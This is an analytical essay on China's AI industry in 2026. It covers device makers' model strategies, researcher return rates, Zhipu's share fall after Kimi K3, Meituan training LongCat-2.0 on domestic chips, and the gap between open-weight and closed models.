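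In June, *China's Overlooked AI Model Makers* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) applied the same reasoning to Xiaomi, Meituan and StepFun. Xiaomi sold 165 million phones and delivered 411,000 electric cars in 2025. If its MiMo model makes those products better, the model can pay for itself without Xiaomi selling any tokens. Meituan says it trained its latest model entirely on Chinese chips. It had about 70% of China's food delivery market in mid-2025, and it knows which restaurants are out of stock and where its riders are, which nobody can scrape from the internet. StepFun has no parent company like these, so it is trying to get into phones and cars through partnerships, which leaves it dependent on the manufacturers for distribution.

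Xiaomi also illustrates why Tech Buzz China distrusts rankings. MiMo became the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, while Xiaomi was giving away nearly 80 trillion tokens in a campaign. On 27 May, four days after DeepSeek's announcement, Xiaomi cut MiMo's overseas prices to $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output, the same as DeepSeek's. Xiaomi can afford this because it earns its money from devices.

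Almost nobody outside these companies can check whether the strategy works, because Xiaomi has not disclosed MiMo's revenue or how many people use it on their devices, and Meituan has not published how much its model saves or earns. Tech Buzz China listed these gaps itself.

### Where the researchers come from

About 63% of the researchers in the Atlas have what Tech Buzz China calls a "China-school signal", and all of DeepSeek's core researchers studied in China. The most common foreign link is Microsoft Research Asia, which is based in Beijing. Tech Buzz China concluded that China's AI talent is "mostly domestic".

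The 63% figure is roughly 38 of the site's 61 researchers. Tech Buzz China chose all 61 by hand because they seemed important, so they can't represent the whole field. The post also doesn't define a "signal". If a Chinese bachelor's degree counts as one, the figure includes people like Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua and then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in the United States. Although the project launched under the title *Forget the Leaderboard*, the Atlas ranks all 61 by an "Atlas Score", which Tech Buzz China calls an editorial comparison.

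The figures on PhDs come from a separate, much larger sample. The China Research Collective, a partner in the project, studied 10,969 researchers with Chinese affiliations who published at three leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. According to the Atlas's *PhD cohorts* page, 79% of those with Chinese doctorates now work in China, and those who went abroad tend to return after 7 to 10 years.

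The delay matters because people often cite low return rates as evidence of a brain drain. Suppose that 30% of every group that studies abroad eventually comes home, always between the seventh and tenth year after finishing. If 100 people finished in 2015 and 800 in 2023, then by 2026, 30 people from the first group have returned and none from the second. The overall return rate is about 3%, although the long-run rate is 30%. The field has grown so fast that most Chinese researchers abroad, like the second group, finished too recently to have started returning.

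This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that recent graduates will behave like earlier ones. People who graduated in 2015 made their choices in a different job market, under different visa rules and before ChatGPT. Recent graduates might return more often, because Chinese labs now do work that interests them, or less often, because American labs pay so much.

Other evidence is mixed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working in the United States in 2019 and found that 87 were still there six years later, while 10 had moved to Chinese institutions. Six years is slightly short of the Atlas's 7 to 10, but many of the 100 had probably finished their doctorates well before 2019, so a strong tendency to return should have been more visible. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that the number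 of scientists returning to China, across all sciences, rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. That number would have risen even if the rate of return had stayed constant, because more people went abroad.

The same problem skews the 79% stay rate in the opposite direction. Someone who finished a doctorate in Beijing in 2025 counts as having stayed, even if they will leave for California in 2028. The recent groups are the largest, so 79% probably overstates how many will remain in the long run.

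### Kimi K3 and Zhipu's shares

In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that immediately ranked first for programming on Arena. Its success does not seem to have helped every Chinese lab. Zhipu's shares fell 28% on 17 July and almost 20% on the next trading day, 20 July. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, gave the two-day fall as 40%. MiniMax's shares fell 16% on 17 July.

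K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, more than three times the $4.40 that Zhipu charged for its latest model, GLM-5.2, though both were aimed at programmers with large projects. Zhang (2026), in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* ("Zhipu plunges, and Kimi is only the trigger"), argued that K3 had made investors realise how short a technical lead now lasts. Zhipu had also spent over 93% of the money from its January listing by the end of June.

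More than two-thirds of the fall in Zhipu's shares, from their peak to the low of 20 July, came before K3's release. The peak was HK$2,980, according to Ren (2026), in *唐杰杨植麟师徒对决*, and the price before K3 works out at about HK$1,550. On 8 July selling restrictions ended for some of the investors who had bought shares before trading began, and on 13 July Zhipu sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion. Yang Chen, in *314亿配售后七天浮亏44%*, attributed the second day's fall mainly to the end of the selling restrictions.

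The 28% fall in Zhipu's shares on the day a rival released K3 was probably a reaction by investors to that release, but it doesn't show that Zhipu lost customers. On 17 July there was an unconfirmed rumor that Zhipu's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, four times the API figure for March. If that was true, the business was growing quickly while its shares fell. Zhipu's usage and prices in the months after K3 would be better evidence than two days of trading.

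The price also depends on what investors had expected. Zhipu's shares were at HK$890.5 on 20 July, close to J.P. Morgan's April target of HK$950 for December, so the crash mostly undid an extraordinary rise. MiniMax closed at HK$193.1 the same day, far below J.P. Morgan's target of HK$1,100.

K3 does not directly test Tech Buzz China's claim about V4, which concerned Huawei's chips. It was unclear which chips Moonshot had used, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). But investors reacted similarly both times. Shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend chips, rose 10% on the day of V4's release and as much as 5.4% on the Monday after K3's. Investors seem to have agreed that a strong Chinese model is good for other Chinese companies, but they expected chipmakers to benefit and competing labs to lose.

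## Open-weight releases and training on Chinese chips, January to December 2026

DeepSeek's V4 had shown that Huawei's chips could run a very large model. Training one is harder, because tens of thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and a fault in one can spoil the work of the rest. On 6 July 2026, Tech Buzz China reported in *The Month China Closed the AI Stack* that a Chinese company had now trained a very large model on Chinese chips. It concluded that China had the essential components to train and run leading models on largely Chinese technology.

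### The case for a closed stack

Tech Buzz China used a closed-door meeting in early 2023, held by the technology investment firm Shixiang, as its baseline for the change. Participants broadly agreed that Chinese labs were about two years behind on models. They were more pessimistic about chips because US export controls restricted access, a problem that better engineering could not fix.

Tech Buzz China then listed what a self-sufficient AI industry needs: chips that can train models in large clusters, software that uses those chips efficiently, models worth running, distribution, demand and capital. If one is weak, the others depend on someone else's technology. It argued that two announcements in June had changed that dependence. Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which scored close to the best American models, and the food delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained LongCat-2.0 entirely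 on Chinese chips.

These are two different models, which weakens the argument. The best evidence for a closed stack would be a single model that is both near the frontier and trained on Chinese hardware. The argument therefore depends heavily on how good LongCat-2.0 is and how Meituan trained it.

### GLM-5.2 and the million-token window

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June with 753 billion parameters and an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it without paying. The model can take in a million tokens at once, enough for a whole code repository.

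A window that long normally takes a lot of computation, because each layer of a standard model compares every new token with all the earlier ones. GLM-5.2 uses sparse attention instead. A small component called an indexer gives each earlier token a rough score and picks out the relevant ones, and the layer makes the full comparison only with those. Each score takes little computation, but the indexer still has to go through all million tokens in every layer, so at this length scoring becomes the largest part of the computation.

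Zhipu's solution, IndexShare, reuses one list of relevant tokens across four layers. Meituan does something similar across two layers because, according to its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, the same tokens tend to be important in neighbouring layers. Meituan also trains its model to work with shared lists.

According to Tech Buzz China, IndexShare cuts computation per token by a factor of about 2.9 at full length. If the whole saving comes from doing a quarter as much indexing, indexing must have been about 87% of the computation before. The other 13% plus a quarter of 87% is about 35%, or roughly 1/2.9.

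On FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, GLM-5.2 came about one percentage point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of OpenAI's flagship. Tech Buzz China called GLM-5.2 the first Chinese model to "genuinely approach the top tier of ...". But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on the broader Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, puts it level with GPT-5.4 and 3.4 months behind the closed models. The same chart puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, so GLM-5.2 was probably not the first Chinese model to get this close, except perhaps in programming.

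Zhipu wanted to match Anthropic's Fable 5 more than Opus 4.8. No Chinese rival to Fable 5 existed yet when Elon Musk posted that one would arrive "probably Q1", presumably of 2027, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie replied, "Won't take that long."

Anthropic's Fable models went offline on 12 June after a US export-control order and did not return until 1 July. Whether by luck or by design, Zhipu had a new model available on 13 June for developers who needed a replacement.

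### Why a lab gives its model away

The Fable shutdown shows one attraction of open weights. A customer who has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever a government or the developer does later. This reassures foreign customers who worry about losing access to a Chinese lab's model, which a low price cannot do. Free weights also let developers test a model from a company they have never heard of.

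The lab can still earn money because few customers have the hardware to run such a model themselves. Wen Zhou (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes at its usual precision and 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, recorded just 1,479 downloads of LongCat-2.0 in a month. Most people who want a model this large will pay someone to run it, and Zhipu sells both API access and the coding subscription whose price it kept raising.

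But foreign platforms can take this business, as MERICS pointed out, so Zhipu has to run its own model better or more cheaply than they do. IndexShare lowers Zhipu's costs, but also those of rival hosts. Moonshot has a similar problem and plans to have partners install its models in large companies. Tech Buzz China described this as a bet that a good model and efficient reuse of stored computation matter more than a large delivery team.

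In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert predicted that companies would increasingly use open models for repetitive automated tasks. He thought the models' long-term future depended more on economics than on ability. That seems right for Zhipu and Moonshot, which need revenue to pay for the next model and have no separate business, such as food delivery, to fund it.

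### Western customers

Tech Buzz China thought adoption by Western companies set this cycle apart from earlier excitement about Chinese models. Its examples vary a lot in strength. The strongest is Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote on X that the company was running GLM-5.2 and Kimi in production. He said Coinbase had cut nearly half of its AI spending while using more tokens, which means its average cost per token fell by about half or more, though some of that drop may have come from savings other than from using these models.

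The other companies had committed to less. Shopify and Airbnb had discussed building on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Microsoft was evaluating a modified DeepSeek V4 as a cheaper model for Copilot Cowork, one of its AI products. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by April because its engineers adopted Claude so quickly. That gives Uber a reason to look for something cheaper, but it isn't an example of a company using a Chinese model.

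Even Coinbase's use brings Zhipu no revenue if Coinbase runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers or through an American cloud company.

The price advantage also varies by model. In October Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, a third less for output than it had charged for K3. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. An American company that only wants to spend less therefore no longer has to use a Chinese lab's model.

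### How Meituan trained LongCat-2.0

Meituan's training run was the more surprising of the two June events. When its LongCat team began adapting its software to Chinese chips in July 2023, the usual view was that such chips could run models but not train large ones. The team met with the chip vendor's engineers every week, and by September it had a separate group checking the software one operation at a time.

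Tech Buzz China's account of what went wrong draws on a report by the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi. The first cluster of 10,000 chips failed before training started, because the amount of memory the job needed was a larger number than the scheduling program could store. As the cluster grew to tens of thousands of chips, the team ran into random bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. The chips were not defective, but if each had one such error every ten years, 50,000 of them would have about 14 a day.

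The team also had trouble with deterministic code, which gives exactly the same result every time it runs on the same data. This helps engineers tell a hardware error from normal variation. The first deterministic version of one attention operation ran 20 to 70 times slower than the standard one, so the team had to redesign it.

The first complete training run succeeded around the Lunar New Year of 2024, about seven months after the work began. Meituan waited more than two years to announce this. The team later improved its use of the hardware by more than 50%, partly with a schedule that reduces the time chips spend waiting for one another. Team members said the Chinese chips made smaller numerical errors than people expect, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

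Meituan reports in its model card that LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, with about 48 billion active for any one token. The main training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days", and the team never had to go back to an earlier saved version. On 50,000 chips, a million accelerator-days takes 20 days, so the run probably lasted at least 40 days.

LongCat-2.0 is a good model, though not one of the very best. It scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Meituan measured its own model's score and took the others from their developers' reports, so the lead of less than a point over GPT-5.5 means little. Differences in testing are less likely to explain the ten-point gap to Opus 4.8. LongCat-2.0 also scored lower on a set of graduate-level science questions than all five American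 models with listed scores.

### Whose chips?

Meituan said it trained the model on domestic computing clusters, The Decoder reported in *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. The company has not named the manufacturer. Its English model card mentions only "AI ASIC superpods" (large groups of chips designed specifically for AI) and does not give a country.

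The number of chips is fairly well supported. The Decoder reported more than 50,000, and a story from the Chinese outlet Jiemian, carried by GMT8 Press, cited sources who put it between 50,000 and 60,000. Tech Buzz China described the chips as "widely believed" to be Huawei's Ascend and mentioned the 910C. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* traces this identification to clues such as network speed and memory per chip, and notes that neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it. Huawei is the obvious candidate, but outsiders cannot check who made the chips' parts without a confirmed chip model.

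Tech Buzz China contrasted the announcement with a DeepSeek product manager's remark to investors at an HSBC event in May 2026 that labs were using Chinese chips for training only in "selected small experimental settings". The remark was already wrong about China as a whole. Jiemian had published its report on Meituan's training run in April, on the day DeepSeek released V4. Huawei had trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of its own chips, and Baidu had reportedly trained a version of its ERNIE 5.1 on chips from its subsidiary Kunlunxin.

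The manager may have been talking about DeepSeek alone. If so, Meituan's success does not refute the remark, and DeepSeek still preferred other chips for training even though it had worked hard to run its best model on Huawei's. That preference would be better evidence of the state of Chinese chips than investors' general opinion.

### What still comes from abroad

A model trained without Nvidia's chips can still depend on foreign technology. If Huawei supplied the chips, SMIC probably manufactured them. According to AI Central (2026), SMIC makes its advanced chips with an older kind of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. Most of the machines for this come from the Dutch company ASML. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that they don't sit idle. ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026) lists a Chinese report from January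 that called the shortage of this memory a "strategic chokepoint". Tech Buzz China named the Chinese memory maker CXMT as part of the supply chain believed to be behind LongCat-2.0, but neither CXMT's role nor Huawei's is confirmed.

Chips also remain scarce in China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States.

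Beijing is partly responsible for the shortage. The United States had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, but Nusca (2026), in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, wrote that Chinese officials had reportedly asked some companies in January to halt their orders. Qianer Liu, in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia H200 Chips*, later reported that the government planned to let the biggest AI companies buy a limited number because demand had outrun supply. This exception suggests that the government lacked confidence in China's own chipmakers.

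In the Tech Buzz China newsletter, Rita Luan compared four of the companies that hope to replace Nvidia, including Biren, which aimed at high-end training from the start. She expected success to depend on customers' needs, project costs and outside limits as well as technical ambition. Meituan's experience fits this view, because a customer that has spent three years adapting its software to one chip has a strong reason to stay with it, even if another company's chip is faster.

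A Chinese lab that trains its model partly on Claude's answers still depends on an American lab, even if it uses only Chinese chips. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) wrote that Chinese labs had kept up by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in nearby countries, and training on the output of American models. He reported that in November 2026 the US government and American labs moved to cut off all three.

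Tech Buzz China allowed for some of this. It called the stack "largely domestic", accepted that export controls still matter in much of the chip industry, and said only that they "may no longer prevent" China from training leading models. This narrower claim holds up well, and LongCat-2.0 is good evidence for it. The evidence does not fully support the title's description of the stack as closed.

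### The gap in December

The other half of the argument, that Chinese models have nearly caught up, is easier to test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to find the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it had grown daily since then because no better open model had appeared.

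Three months is much shorter than the two years of early 2023. Raschka's figures also show that K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 before the end of 2026, so Tang Jie was right and Musk was too cautious. However, the model came from Moonshot, not Tang's own company.

In October, Barry of Epoch AI had found a gap twice as long (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). His index covers only cybersecurity, where the best open model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. This narrower focus seems to explain most of the difference. On Epoch AI's general index, open models had been four months behind on average since January, which is close to Raschka's result.

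Barry's comparison also came out before K3.1 Pro, but the new model may not have narrowed the gap much. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) before releasing the weights. Labs can monitor how people use a model on their own servers but not how they use downloaded copies, so a longer gap in cybersecurity is partly a choice. A model half a year behind can still do harm. Bogaart and colleagues described a test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each.

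Raschka's three months may still be too short a general estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, even unintentionally. K3.1 Pro did much better on standard tests than in use. Willison reported that only Claude Opus 5.5 beat it on Artificial Analysis's main index, but it came thirteenth on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they handle real users' tasks.

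Weijin Research, Tech Buzz China's partner, is more cautious than the July article. Introducing Lambert's work in *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the Rankings*, it wrote that open models were increasingly unlikely to match closed labs "in every dimension", even though they had not fallen behind in ways that are easy to measure. Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months, from between three and six, as the November restrictions take effect. Moonshot finished K3.1 Pro before the restrictions began, so the first real test will be the models that Chinese labs train in 2027.
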